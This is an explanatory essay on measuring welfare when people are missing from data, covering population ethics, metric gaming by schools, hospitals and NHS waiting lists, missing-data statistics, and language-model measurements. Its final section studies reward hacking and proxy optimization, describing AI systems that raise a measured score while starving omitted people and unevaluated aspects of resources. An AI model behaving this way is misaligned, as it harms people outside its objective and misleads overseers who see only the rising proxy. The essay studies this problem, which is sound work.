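Average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, has the same problem. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in 1989 that it "cannot escape recommending the death of all those below the social mean" (quoted in Kanbur and Mukherjee). This goes further than the mortality paradox, because many people below the mean have good lives. The recommendation also has no natural stopping point, since each death raises the mean and puts more of the survivors below it.

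One reply is to average over whole lives and include everyone who ever lives. Suppose a woman's life is worth 3 points a year and she dies at 40 instead of 80. Her lifetime total falls from 240 to 120, but the number of people who have lived stays the same, so the average falls. Killing someone whose remaining years would be good therefore no longer counts as an improvement. But creating a happy person whose life would be slightly below average still counts as making things worse, and creating a few miserable people can count as better than creating many moderately happy ones, if the larger group would lower the average more.

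Total utilitarianism adds up welfare instead of averaging it, so a death lowers the total by whatever good the person's future held. Its best-known problem is that, for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level theories avoid this by subtracting a fixed level from each life's welfare before adding, but they imply that creating someone with a good life below that level makes things worse.

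These theories disagree mainly about who should come into existence, and less about deaths. In their whole-life versions, a person who dies stays in the calculation, and the lost years count as a loss. Kanbur and Mukherjee's correction applies the same idea to a poverty rate.

### Schools and hospitals that choose whom to measure

People also leave a measured population alive, like users who quit a service or pupils whose school keeps them out of a test.

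Florida began grading schools on a new statewide test in the 1990s, and the scores of many pupils with disabilities did not count towards the grade. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) followed individual pupils in six large counties before and after the test was introduced. Schools became significantly more likely to reclassify low-income and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled, mostly in schools serving poor areas.

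That result alone doesn't prove gaming, because a new test could also help teachers notice real learning difficulties. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, distinguished the two by testing whether exemptions followed Texas's school rating formula, which should not affect real learning difficulties. The formula relied partly on the pass rates of separate ethnic and economic groups, so exempting a weak pupil could improve a school's rating or achieve nothing, depending on the pupil's group. Cullen and Reback compared changes in exemptions between groups in the same school, between schools, and under different versions of the rules, and found that exemptions followed the incentives to what they call a moderate degree.

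In El Paso, Texas, a court established that the exclusion was deliberate. The school superintendent, Lorenzo García, ran a scheme to keep weak pupils out of the tenth grade, whose test results counted under federal law. Staff held some pupils back in the ninth grade, moved others straight to the eleventh, and pressed others to leave. The New York Times reported in 2012 that one high school had 381 first-year pupils in the autumn of 2007 but only 170 second-year pupils a year later. Some of the other pupils had presumably moved away or dropped out for ordinary reasons. García pleaded guilty to fraud and received a sentence of three and a half years.

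Hospitals can select patients in a similar way. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. Officials adjusted the rates for each patient's recorded risk, but doctors can see signs of frailty that the records omit. A hospital could therefore still improve its figure by turning away the sickest patients, whose surgical outcomes would then be missing not at random (MNAR).

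*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in those two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication began. Bypass patients in the reporting states became healthier relative to those in other states, by roughly 4 to 5% measured by their hospital spending in the previous year. The paper also examined everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not surgeons operated on them, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who has a heart attack. In this wider group, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Earlier research that followed only patients who had surgery had found falling death rates in New York.

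### Removals from England's waiting lists

In England, the hardest part is distinguishing gaming from honest record-keeping. The National Health Service (NHS) publishes a monthly count of cases, called pathways, waiting for planned hospital treatment. A pathway starts with a referral and ends when treatment begins or the hospital closes the case for another reason, such as the patient's death or a decision not to treat. One patient can be on several pathways. Ministers cite the falling total as evidence of progress, and the NHS had a target for 65% of waits to be under 18 weeks by March 2026.

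Removing long waits from the data improves both figures. If 62 of 100 pathways are under 18 weeks, deleting five of the other 38 raises the share to 65.3% without treating anyone.

Many pathways do leave the list without a record that anyone completed them. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) calculates their number as a residual:

unreported removals = list at start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at end

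The health minister Karin Smyth (2026) told Parliament in a written answer that 21.8 million pathways left the list in the year to March 2026. Of these, 18.6 million were completed and 3.18 million, nearly 15%, were unreported removals.

These removals are large enough to determine whether the list grows or shrinks. *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025) found that hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals in May 2025, yet the list shrank. Over the two previous financial years, unreported removals averaged 244,578 a month, about 3% of the list. A Sky News analysis carried by the local radio station This is The Coast estimated that the list would have fallen by 110,000 under the Labour government, instead of 330,000, if removals had stayed at their earlier level. It also attributed 83% of the list's change of direction to clinical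 activity, which is hard to reconcile with the first estimate.

Many unreported removals have an innocent explanation. If a hospital discovers in June that it treated someone in April, it takes the pathway off the list but cannot add it to June's completed cases. Deleted duplicates also appear as unreported removals, and missed first appointments can too. According to NHS England, unreported removals averaged 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021.

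NHS England also looked at why pathways disappeared. Among the unreported removals in 2025 with a recorded reason, 49% ended because the patient started treatment, almost the same share as for completed pathways. But only 113,000 records had a reason, out of roughly three million removals a year, and nobody has shown that the rest are similar. In a broader check, NHS England linked the removals to hospital records and found that at least 73% involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87% of completed pathways. The true shares are probably higher, since it left out scans and some care it could not match to a pathway. But a single consultation counts as care, and a patient who has had one may still need an operation.

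The financial incentives give more reason for concern. Stuart Andrew (2026), the opposition's health spokesman, compiled figures from ministers' answers to 26 questions from members of Parliament. The NHS paid £33 for each additional pathway closed above an agreed baseline, as part of a drive to check waiting lists, known as validation. These payments totalled £32.5 million in 2025–26. During a validation "sprint" from April to June 2025, hospitals removed about 250,000 more pathways than in the same period a year earlier. Official guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital returns a patient to the referring doctor, but the government gave no evidence of how often hospitals comply. It also said it does not hold the number of pathways removed through validation.

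The timing of the removals also suggests gaming, though managers might leave honest cleaning of the list until a deadline approaches. The NHS met its 65% target in March 2026, and HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, quoted experts who attributed most of that month's improvement to a "record" spike in unreported removals. The waiting list grew again in April, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026).

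In one comparison of hospital trusts, however, extra removals don't explain why some trusts did better. The Health Foundation, a think tank, studied 20 trusts in a scheme that sent teams of specialists to help cut waiting lists. Healthcare Management reports the results in *Think tank – waiting lists*. For every 100 cases on the list at the start, trusts in the scheme made 39.7 unreported removals over a year, compared with 41.7 elsewhere. Their lists still shrank more, by 5.7% compared with 1.3%, mainly because they received fewer referrals. But in both groups, new cases outnumbered completed ones, and the lists would have grown by more than a third without the removals.

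The most direct way to find wrongful removals would be to follow the people removed and count how many still needed treatment or had to rejoin the list. Andrew asked for this information, but the government did not supply it. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) reviewed the figures in *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* and concluded that they still met official standards but that the public needed a much clearer account of unreported removals. NHS England has since added these removals to its published data and planned a study in summer and autumn 2026 of the reasons for them.

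Even honest cleaning can make the trend misleading. Suppose 100,000 pathways on last year's list belonged to people hospitals had already treated. Deleting them makes this year's total correct, but the resulting fall of 100,000 comes from last year's overcount rather than from treating patients.

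## What the observed data can say about the people missing from it

NHS England has a recorded reason for only a small fraction of its unreported removals. To describe the rest, an analyst must either assume that they resemble the recorded ones or work out what could be true of them without that assumption. Anyone studying the welfare of people missing from a dataset faces the same choice.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. A larger sample reduces sampling error, which arises because a survey interviews only some of the people it could reach. But even a very large sample cannot determine the exact value of a quantity that the data do not identify. At best, the data partially identify it, meaning they confine it to a range. In the example of 1,000 people, interviewing the 900 measured people every day for a year would reveal nothing about the other 100.

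### Two explanations that fit the same answers

Suppose a survey interviewed 1,000 people last year and recorded whether each was doing well or struggling. This year, 900 of them answer again. The first three columns of figures show what the survey observed, and the last two show estimates of how many nonrespondents are struggling now.

| Status last year | Doing well now | Struggling now | No answer | Nonrespondents struggling, if MAR | Nonrespondents struggling, if MNAR |
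|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing well | 540 | 60 | 40 | 4 | 28 |
| Struggling | 180 | 120 | 60 | 24 | 56 |
| Total | 720 | 180 | 100 | 28 | 84 |

One analyst assumes that the chance of answering depends only on last year's status, so the data are missing at random (MAR). The 40 nonrespondents who were doing well last year should then resemble the 600 respondents who were doing well, 10% of whom are struggling now. She counts 4 of the 40 as struggling and, by the same reasoning, 24 of the 60 nonrespondents who were struggling last year. She estimates that 208 of all 1,000 people, or 20.8%, are struggling now.

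Her colleague assumes that the chance of answering depends only on how people are doing now, so the data are missing not at random (MNAR). From the figures, he then infers that 98% of the people who are doing well answered, compared with 68% of those who are struggling. He counts 84 of the nonrespondents as struggling, so he estimates that 264 people, or 26.4%, are struggling in total.

Both models reproduce every observed number exactly, so neither fits better. Interviewing a million people instead of 1,000 would multiply each number in the table by 1,000 and leave the two percentages unchanged.

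Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that an analyst can always construct such a pair, because for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. The proof splits a fitted model into three parts: how common each pattern of missing values is, how the observed values vary within each pattern, and how the missing values vary given the observed ones. The data constrain only the first two parts. The third comes entirely from the model's assumptions, so an analyst can replace it with what MAR implies without changing the fit. In the table, that means dividing the nonrespondents in the same proportions as respondents with the same status last year, which gives the 4 and the 24. Unless the original model was already MAR, the replacement changes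 the predictions about the missing people.

A good fit therefore cannot show that a model is right about the missing people, but the data can still rule out some models. A third of the respondents who are struggling now were doing well last year, and the MNAR model above requires at least the same share among nonrespondents. If more than two-thirds of the nonrespondents had been struggling last year, that model would have failed. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) develops tests for several kinds of MAR and MNAR models with gaps in more than one variable. These tests can reject the extra restrictions in a particular model, but not MAR in the broad sense that Molenberghs and colleagues use. Nabi and Bhattacharya also point out that in many cases nobody can test whether a variable influences its own missingness. Welfare metrics depend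 heavily on whether it does, since unhappiness itself may keep people from answering.

The choice of model can change the estimate a great deal. Four weeks before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, a survey asked people whether they supported independence and whether they would attend. The government treated staying away as a "no", so analysts needed to estimate the share who would both attend and vote "yes". Many people answered "don't know". Molenberghs and colleagues report estimates from nine models of these missing answers, ranging from 74.1% to 89.2%. The actual share in the plebiscite was 88.5%. Assuming MAR gave 89.2%, or 88.3% when analysts also used answers to a related question about secession. An MNAR model from an earlier analysis gave 78.2%.

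Molenberghs and colleagues take this as evidence that MAR is a sensible main assumption. It supports MAR, but it comes from one survey, and analysts could tell which model did best only because they could compare the estimates with the vote that followed.

### Why a very large survey can still be wrong

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that shows how little the size of a non-random sample may be worth. It rearranges the nonresponse formula that Groves and Couper use:

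error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, which measures how much people differ on it. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and having a high value. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and by very little if the population is large. When people choose whether to take part, ρ can be larger.

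The formula depends on f, the share of the population in the data, and even a very large sample can be a small share of a country. *Missing data as data* gives the matching formula for effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. It is approximately f / ((1 − f) × ρ²). If 2.3 million volunteers make up 1% of a population and ρ is 0.005, their data are as accurate as a random sample of about 400 people.

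Covid-19 vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to measure this error, because the US government kept its own count of vaccinated people. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with two large online surveys. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, which is typically how far off a random sample of about eight people would be. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses a week, was 14 points too high.

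Meng's formula is an identity, so these surveys could not have refuted it. They do show that a small correlation can cause a large error. With 250,000 responses from about 250 million adults, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.01 is enough to produce the 17-point error.

A later study, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found a similar pattern in India. A survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated the vaccination rate by 37 percentage points on average, while a designed survey about a tenth of the size overestimated it by 14. The larger survey also had narrower confidence intervals, so its worse estimate looked more precise. Life satisfaction has no official count to compare a survey with, so nobody can calculate ρ for it.

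### The range that needs no assumption about the missing

An analyst who makes no assumption about the missing can still put limits on the true mean. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, derive them from the identity behind the running example by setting the unknown mean of the missing to the lowest and then the highest possible value. On a scale from 0 to 10, with m again the missing share, this gives

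lowest possible true mean = (1 − m) × measured mean

highest possible true mean = (1 − m) × measured mean + 10m

The data are consistent with every value between these limits, so narrowing them requires an assumption. The range stays 10m points wide however many people are interviewed.

| | Before | After policy A | After policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing share | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Measured mean | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
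| Lowest possible true mean | 5.40 | 5.58 | 5.27 |
| Highest possible true mean | 6.40 | 6.58 | 6.77 |
| True mean | 5.70 | 5.68 | 5.70 |

Policy B makes 50 badly-off people drop out of the survey. This raises the measured mean, but it also widens the range and lowers its bottom end. Policy A diverts clinic staff away from people the survey misses, which raises both ends of the range.

The change in the true mean under policy A could be as low as 5.58 − 6.40 = −0.82 or as high as 6.58 − 5.40 = +1.18. Its sign is unknown. To guarantee that the true mean has risen, the measured people's gain would have to outweigh the most that the missing could lose, which is a fall from 10 to 0:

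(1 − m) × gain > 10m, so gain > 10m / (1 − m) = 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 points

Policy A raises measured scores by 0.2, less than a fifth of the required gain. If only 1% of people were missing, a gain of just over 0.10 would be enough. If 30% were missing, measured scores would have to rise by 4.29 points, which is impossible on a 10-point scale when the average is already 6.0.

The same reasoning works for a poverty rate. Before either policy, 50 measured people are below the poverty line, so the true rate lies between 5% and 15%, depending on how many of the 100 missing people are poor. All 100 are, so the true rate is 15%. Average income is harder to bound, because income has no upper limit and a few very rich missing people could raise the mean by any amount. The median can still be bounded. With 10% of people missing, it must lie between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the measured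 values.

Horowitz and Manski applied the method to a long-running US survey of young people. Of the 6,812 people in the original sample, 5,556 reported their employment status in 1991, and 78.0% of those had a job. The true rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%, depending on how many of the others had jobs. Sampling error added only about 1.3 percentage points to the lower limit and 1.1 to the upper one, so nonresponse created far more uncertainty than sampling did. Statisticians had used such ranges in 1954 to assess the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, but Horowitz and Manski note that later work on nonresponse did not take up the idea.

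One reason may be that the ranges are often too wide to be useful. *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions* (Kline and Santos, 2013) calls them "overly conservative" for most applied problems, because they allow for patterns of missing data that most researchers would find implausible. In the running example, a fall of 0.82 is possible only if all 100 missing people go from a perfect score to zero.

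In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) accepts that a range is a weaker conclusion than a single number, but argues that a stronger conclusion needs stronger assumptions, which make the result less credible. He calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Researchers who disagree about those assumptions can also still accept the same worst-case range. Kline and Santos quote a version of this defence and don't dispute it, but they want more than the agreed range when it is uninformative.

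Policy A gives some support to each side. The worst case is far-fetched, but a loss of only 2 points per missing person, a fifth of what the worst case allows, was enough to lower the true mean. Ruling out the extremes would not have shown whether the policy helped.

### Assuming that the missing resemble the measured

To replace the range with a single number, analysts usually assume MAR. They then either weight the respondents, as in the running example, or use imputation, which fills each gap with a value based on similar respondents.

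The right way to fill in a missing score depends on the metric. Suppose the poverty line is 4 and three respondents similar to a missing person score 2, 6 and 7. Giving the missing person their average, 5, is reasonable when estimating a mean, but it counts that person as not poor even though one of the three similar respondents is. Multiple imputation deals with this by drawing the missing value at random from similar respondents and repeating the draw several times. If MAR holds, the variation between rounds reflects how uncertain the imputed values are, but it doesn't account for the possibility that MAR is false.

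Weights can also contain an assumption that nobody intended. When Horowitz and Manski applied the youth survey's published weights, the estimated employment rate rose from 78.0% to 79.6%. That estimate is right only if 86.7% of nonrespondents had jobs, but other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to be employed than those who stayed. The survey's designers had meant the weights for a larger combined sample, but researchers often used them on this smaller one.

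An adjusted estimate can fall outside the range of possible values. Horowitz and Manski show that this can happen with weights, which change how much the observed answers count, but not with imputation, which leaves those answers unchanged. Dropping everyone with an incomplete answer can have the same result. In the Slovenian survey, this gave an estimate of 92.8%, although the highest possible figure was 90.4%, because it discarded people who skipped one question but whose answer to the other already made them a "no".

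In the running example, the analyst would still report a false gain under policy A if she imputed the missing scores. The 100 scores she filled in would rise along with those of the measured people in the same district, so her metric would show gains for the people the policy harmed.

### Allowing for differences between the missing and the measured

Selection models drop the MAR assumption and describe people's outcomes and their decisions to respond together. In economist James Heckman's 1979 version, the unmeasured influences on both follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable form of the bell curve. Researchers can then infer the missing outcomes from the shape of the observed distribution, but their estimates are only as reliable as the assumption of normality.

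A variable that affects whether people respond but is unrelated to their outcomes gives a firmer basis for estimating the mean. For example, a survey could offer a payment to a random half of its sample. Both halves have the same true mean on average, so that mean must lie where their worst-case ranges overlap. Manski points out that if the ranges don't overlap, the assumption that the variable is unrelated to outcomes is false. Kline and Santos say that such variables are usually hard to find. A payment also cannot attract people whom the survey never contacts.

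They propose varying the assumption and reporting how far it can weaken before the conclusion fails. Their index, k, runs from 0 under MAR to 1 in the worst case. It can be read as the largest share of the missing people who may differ from the measured people, with the rest following the same distribution as those measured. On this reading, and without information about districts, the change in the true mean under policy A lies between 0.2 − 1.02k and 0.2 + 0.98k. The reported gain is therefore secure only if k is below about 0.2, meaning that at least four-fifths of the missing people resemble those in the data.

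| Assumption about the 100 missing people | Change in the true mean under policy A |
|---|---|
| None | −0.82 to +1.18 |
| At least half resemble the measured people (k = 0.5) | −0.31 to +0.69 |
| Nobody gains, and nobody loses more than 1 point | +0.08 to +0.18 |
| The policy does not affect them | +0.18 |
| They fare like measured people in their district (MAR) | +0.20 |
| What happened | −0.02 |

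Every assumption in the table that is strong enough to determine the sign gives the wrong one. The example was built to include diversion, so it doesn't show that such assumptions usually fail. But we can't tell from the measured scores alone when they do.

Kline and Santos applied their method to US wage data in which weekly earnings were missing for about a quarter of the people studied. The well-known rise in the financial return to schooling between 1980 and 1990 still held under fairly large departures from MAR, except among the lowest earners, but conclusions about changes between 1990 and 2000 did not hold under even small ones. To measure the actual departures, they used a 1973 survey linked to tax records. People with very high and very low earnings were the most likely to lack valid survey answers, the same U-shape that Bollinger and colleagues later found.

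An analyst who knows why data are missing can sometimes recover a single number without assuming the data are missing at random (MAR). Mohan and Pearl (2019), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, draw the reasons as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and treat whether each value is missing as one of the effects. If income affects whether people report their income, and the survey asks about nothing else, no method can recover the true distribution of income, however many people respond. Nabi and colleagues call this self-censoring.

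Mohan and Pearl show that a variable observed for everyone can overcome the problem. In the survey that interviewed 1,000 people twice, last year's status can do this. Among respondents, 75% of those doing well now were doing well last year, compared with 33% of those struggling now. Among all 1,000 people, 64% were doing well last year. If only current status affects who answers, the 75% and 33% also hold for nonrespondents. The only mixture of the two groups that gives 64% overall is then 73.6% doing well and 26.4% struggling, which is the MNAR estimate in the table of answers.

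The calculation goes wrong if last year's status affects response other than through current status. For example, people who were struggling last year might have moved house more often and be harder to find, however they are doing now.

Other MNAR problems are solvable because no variable affects whether its own value is missing. In one model that Nabi and colleagues analyse, each of two variables affects only whether the other is missing. Illness might stop people from reporting their income, for instance, while poverty keeps them from seeing the doctor who would record their illness. If nothing else affects which values are missing, an analyst can use the people with complete data to estimate how strongly each variable affects the other's gaps, then weight those people accordingly. The method fails if illness itself also keeps people from seeing the doctor.

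These methods all need some information about the missing person, or at least some complete records from people with every combination of values. A survey that never reaches a homeless shelter has neither for the people living there.

### When a policy changes who answers

A policy can change who answers a survey as well as how people are doing. In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed a method for estimating a policy's average effect on the people who would answer with or without it. The method requires a randomized trial and assumes that the policy affects response in only one direction, so if it makes some people stop answering, it doesn't make others start.

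Suppose a government tries policy B on one randomly chosen group of 1,000 people and leaves another group of 1,000 alone. In the untreated group, 900 people answer and their mean is 6.0. In the treated group, 850 answer and their mean is 6.2. The untreated respondents must include about 50 people who would have stopped answering under the policy, but nobody knows which ones. Lee's method removes 50 people from the untreated respondents in the two most extreme ways. Without the 50 lowest scorers, the untreated mean is 6.2 and the estimated effect is zero. Without 50 of the highest scorers, the mean is 5.99 and the estimated effect is +0.21. The true effect, zero, is at the bottom of this range, so the apparent gain of 0.2 is no longer certain.

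The method does not help with policy A. The policy doesn't change who answers, so there is nobody to remove, and both of Lee's bounds equal a gain of exactly 0.2. That figure is correct for the people who answer, but it doesn't cover the people in the shelter. The method therefore can't detect diversion, although it does protect against exit.

### Predictions from language models

Many services have records of people who never answer a survey, such as transcripts of their conversations with staff. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) use language models to turn such records into rough measurements, such as a yes-or-no judgement of whether the service solved a customer's problem. These measurements serve the same purpose as last year's status in the two-year survey.

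Their central assumption is that, among people with the same true rating and recorded characteristics, the language model's judgement is unrelated to whether the person answered. The judgements can be inaccurate or biased, as long as the errors follow the same pattern for respondents and nonrespondents.

For each possible rating, let w be the number of nonrespondents for every respondent. The two-year survey has two such unknowns, and last year's status supplies two equations:

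540 × w(well) + 60 × w(struggling) = 40

180 × w(well) + 120 × w(struggling) = 60

The solution, 1/45 and 7/15, gives 16 nonrespondents who are doing well and 84 who are struggling. With five possible ratings and a yes-or-no measurement, there are five unknowns but only two equations, so many solutions are possible. Linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing or minimizing a sum under constraints, finds the solutions with the highest and lowest mean rating. The range between those two means is never wider than the worst-case range.

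Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. The worst-case range for the mean rating was 2.05 points wide on average. Adding the language models' measurements narrowed the range by 89%, to 0.23 points, and the midpoint of the narrower range was within 0.06 of the true mean on average. Asking the model factual questions from the standpoint of a service auditor worked better than asking it to imitate the customer. Imitation relied on personal details that may also affect whether someone leaves a rating, which would violate the central assumption.

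The gain in precision is impressive, but the test was favourable in that it used simulated nonresponse. The data set had a rating for every conversation, so the researchers had language models play the customers and decide who would leave one. Real nonrespondents may behave differently. The experiment also provides little evidence about the worst-off, since only two of the 3,300 conversations had the lowest rating and 91% were rated 3 or 4. The method accounts for nonrespondents by scaling up the number of respondents with the same rating, so if nobody with the lowest rating answers, its estimate will include nobody with that rating.

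A further problem could arise when a group is rare in a language model's training data. Suppose the two-year survey uses a language model's reading of caseworkers' notes instead of last year's status, and the model wrongly labels a third of the struggling respondents as doing well. If it also mislabels a third of the struggling nonrespondents, the method still gives the correct figure of 26.4%. But if many nonrespondents come from a community whose way of describing hardship was rare in the training data, the model might mislabel half of the struggling nonrespondents. The estimate would then fall to 23.0%, undercounting struggling people.

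Chen and colleagues cite research showing that language models' outputs differ from human behaviour, but they checked their central assumption without dividing customers into groups. They offer a sensitivity parameter that widens the range to allow for violations of the assumption. An analyst can also apply the method to each group separately if the group has enough respondents. To find out whether a model is inaccurate for a group's nonrespondents, the analyst needs true answers from some of them, for example from a follow-up sample. When there are no records of people in a shelter, a language model has no text about them, so their range stays as wide as the worst-case range.

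## What an optimizer does to people its objective leaves out

Leaving the people in a shelter out of a survey does not in itself change their lives, but a system that maximizes the survey's average may change them, because it also decides where money and staff go. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved how, under certain conditions, such a system affects anything its objective omits.

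### Two theorems about incomplete objectives

The model describes the world with L attributes, s₁ to s_L. The system designer's true utility, U(s), rises when any attribute rises. C(s), which measures the use of shared resources, also rises with each attribute and must stay at or below zero. Once C(s) reaches zero, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, bᵢ.

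The system maximizes a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). It keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

Theorem 1 covers the case in which the world eventually settles down. Every omitted attribute k then ends at its floor:

final value of sₖ = bₖ

When the system has finished optimizing, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could raise the proxy further by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

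A floor need not be a bad place to end up, and gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the designer must end up worse off. Take any level of true utility u, however low, and consider the states of the world that are both possible and at least that good:

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, so that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the world stays both possible and acceptable. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, optimization brings true utility down to u or below if the floor for that attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, some incomplete proxy can go as high as possible while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

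Whether the condition holds depends on the trade-offs between attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Given some technical assumptions, the set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute rises. This happens when further gains matter less and less, or require more and more resources. Taking resources from omitted attributes may then be worthwhile at first, but each further transfer is a worse trade than the last.

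### Four people, two of them measured

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Optimizing a proxy that includes only two of the four eventually leaves true utility lower than at the start, whichever two they are.

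The same numbers can represent the welfare of four people. This applies the model beyond its original setting, in which the attributes are things that a single designer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave aggregating several people's preferences to future work. Suppose the proxy is the combined welfare of two people, the other two are missing from the data, and nobody's welfare can fall below zero. The table shows one possible path, on which all resources are in use and the two people in each pair always have equal scores.

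| Each measured person | Each missing person | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first moves resources from two well-off people to two badly-off ones, which raises the true total to 20, the highest possible. After that it does harm, but the measured total keeps rising, so someone who sees only that figure can't tell that anything has changed. The last step is the most wasteful, because each measured person gains only 0.07 points while each missing person loses a full point.

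The outcome depends heavily on the floor. If a minimum income or a right to emergency care kept everyone at 4 or above, the measured people would end at 5.83 each and the true total would be 19.7. By Theorem 1, the missing people would still end at their floor, but the total would lose almost nothing.

### When the missing keep their share, or the total does not fall

Theorem 1 also requires rivalry, meaning that resources taken from missing people can benefit measured ones. Economists who study incentives make a similar distinction between tasks. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. Clean air and disease control are hard to provide to measured people alone, so a system that improves either will often help missing people too.

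Public goods protect people missing from the data only if those goods are also the best option for the measured people. Suppose each unit of a budget can either improve the water supply, which raises all four people's welfare by 0.3 points each, or pay for private clinics, which raise the two measured people's welfare by 0.4 points each. Water adds 1.2 points in total and clinics add 0.8, but the system chooses clinics because water adds only 0.6 points to the measured total. If clinics added only 0.2 points per person, the system would choose water, and the missing people would gain as much as everyone else.

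Even with full rivalry, the total need not fall. Suppose the four people's scores, rather than their squares, can add up to at most 20. The system then moves from 5 each to 10, 10, 0 and 0. The missing people lose everything, but the total is still 20. The compactness condition of Theorem 2 fails here because one person's score could rise without limit while another's fell by the same amount. Whether the outcome is worse depends on how the designer weighs people's welfare. If true utility is the sum of the square roots of the scores, which gives extra weight to the badly-off, it falls from 8.9 to 6.3.

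The system's objective may also give some weight to people missing from the data. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) study an AI agent that responds partly to its evaluation and partly to the designer's true goal. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among aspects of its work, with diminishing returns on each. They prove that it gives unevaluated aspects no more effort than the best possible allocation would, and normally less, however much of the true goal it has absorbed.

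Their model fits the four people exactly if a person's welfare is the square root of the effort the agent devotes to them and total effort is 100. An agent that gives half its weight to the measured total and half to everyone's welfare produces a welfare of 6.3 for each measured person and 3.2 for each missing person, for a true total of 19.0. If the agent gives only a tenth of its weight to the measured total, these values become 5.3 and 4.7, and the true total is within 0.03 of the maximum.

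Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without achieving what its designers want, is structural and not a "correctable bug". The theorem guarantees some shortfall but doesn't specify its size, and a small one may be tolerable. The shortfall is also measured against the ideal allocation, so people missing from the data could still be better off than before the system existed. Wang and Huang accept that effort on related aspects can benefit neglected ones, as in the water example, but they expect this to reduce the problem rather than remove it.

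### How hard the system optimizes

In the table of four people, a system that stopped at 5 each would have been an unqualified success. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can supply about the true goal, some proxy containing no more than that information will improve on the starting point if it is optimized weakly enough.

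For very capable systems, they reach the opposite conclusion. A system that can bring about almost anything will find outcomes that score well for reasons the designer never considered. A safe proxy must contain enough information to identify many safe outcomes, because the system may be unable to achieve any particular one. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one such outcome might take terabytes of data, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

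The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome is no evidence about the value of another. An extension allows for clusters of similar outcomes but still treats the clusters as unrelated. This is a strong assumption for welfare, because the fact that a policy is good for 900 people is usually evidence about how the other 100 will fare, though in cases of diversion that evidence is misleading.

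Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens to the true goal as a system selects for ever higher values of the proxy. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They find that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are.

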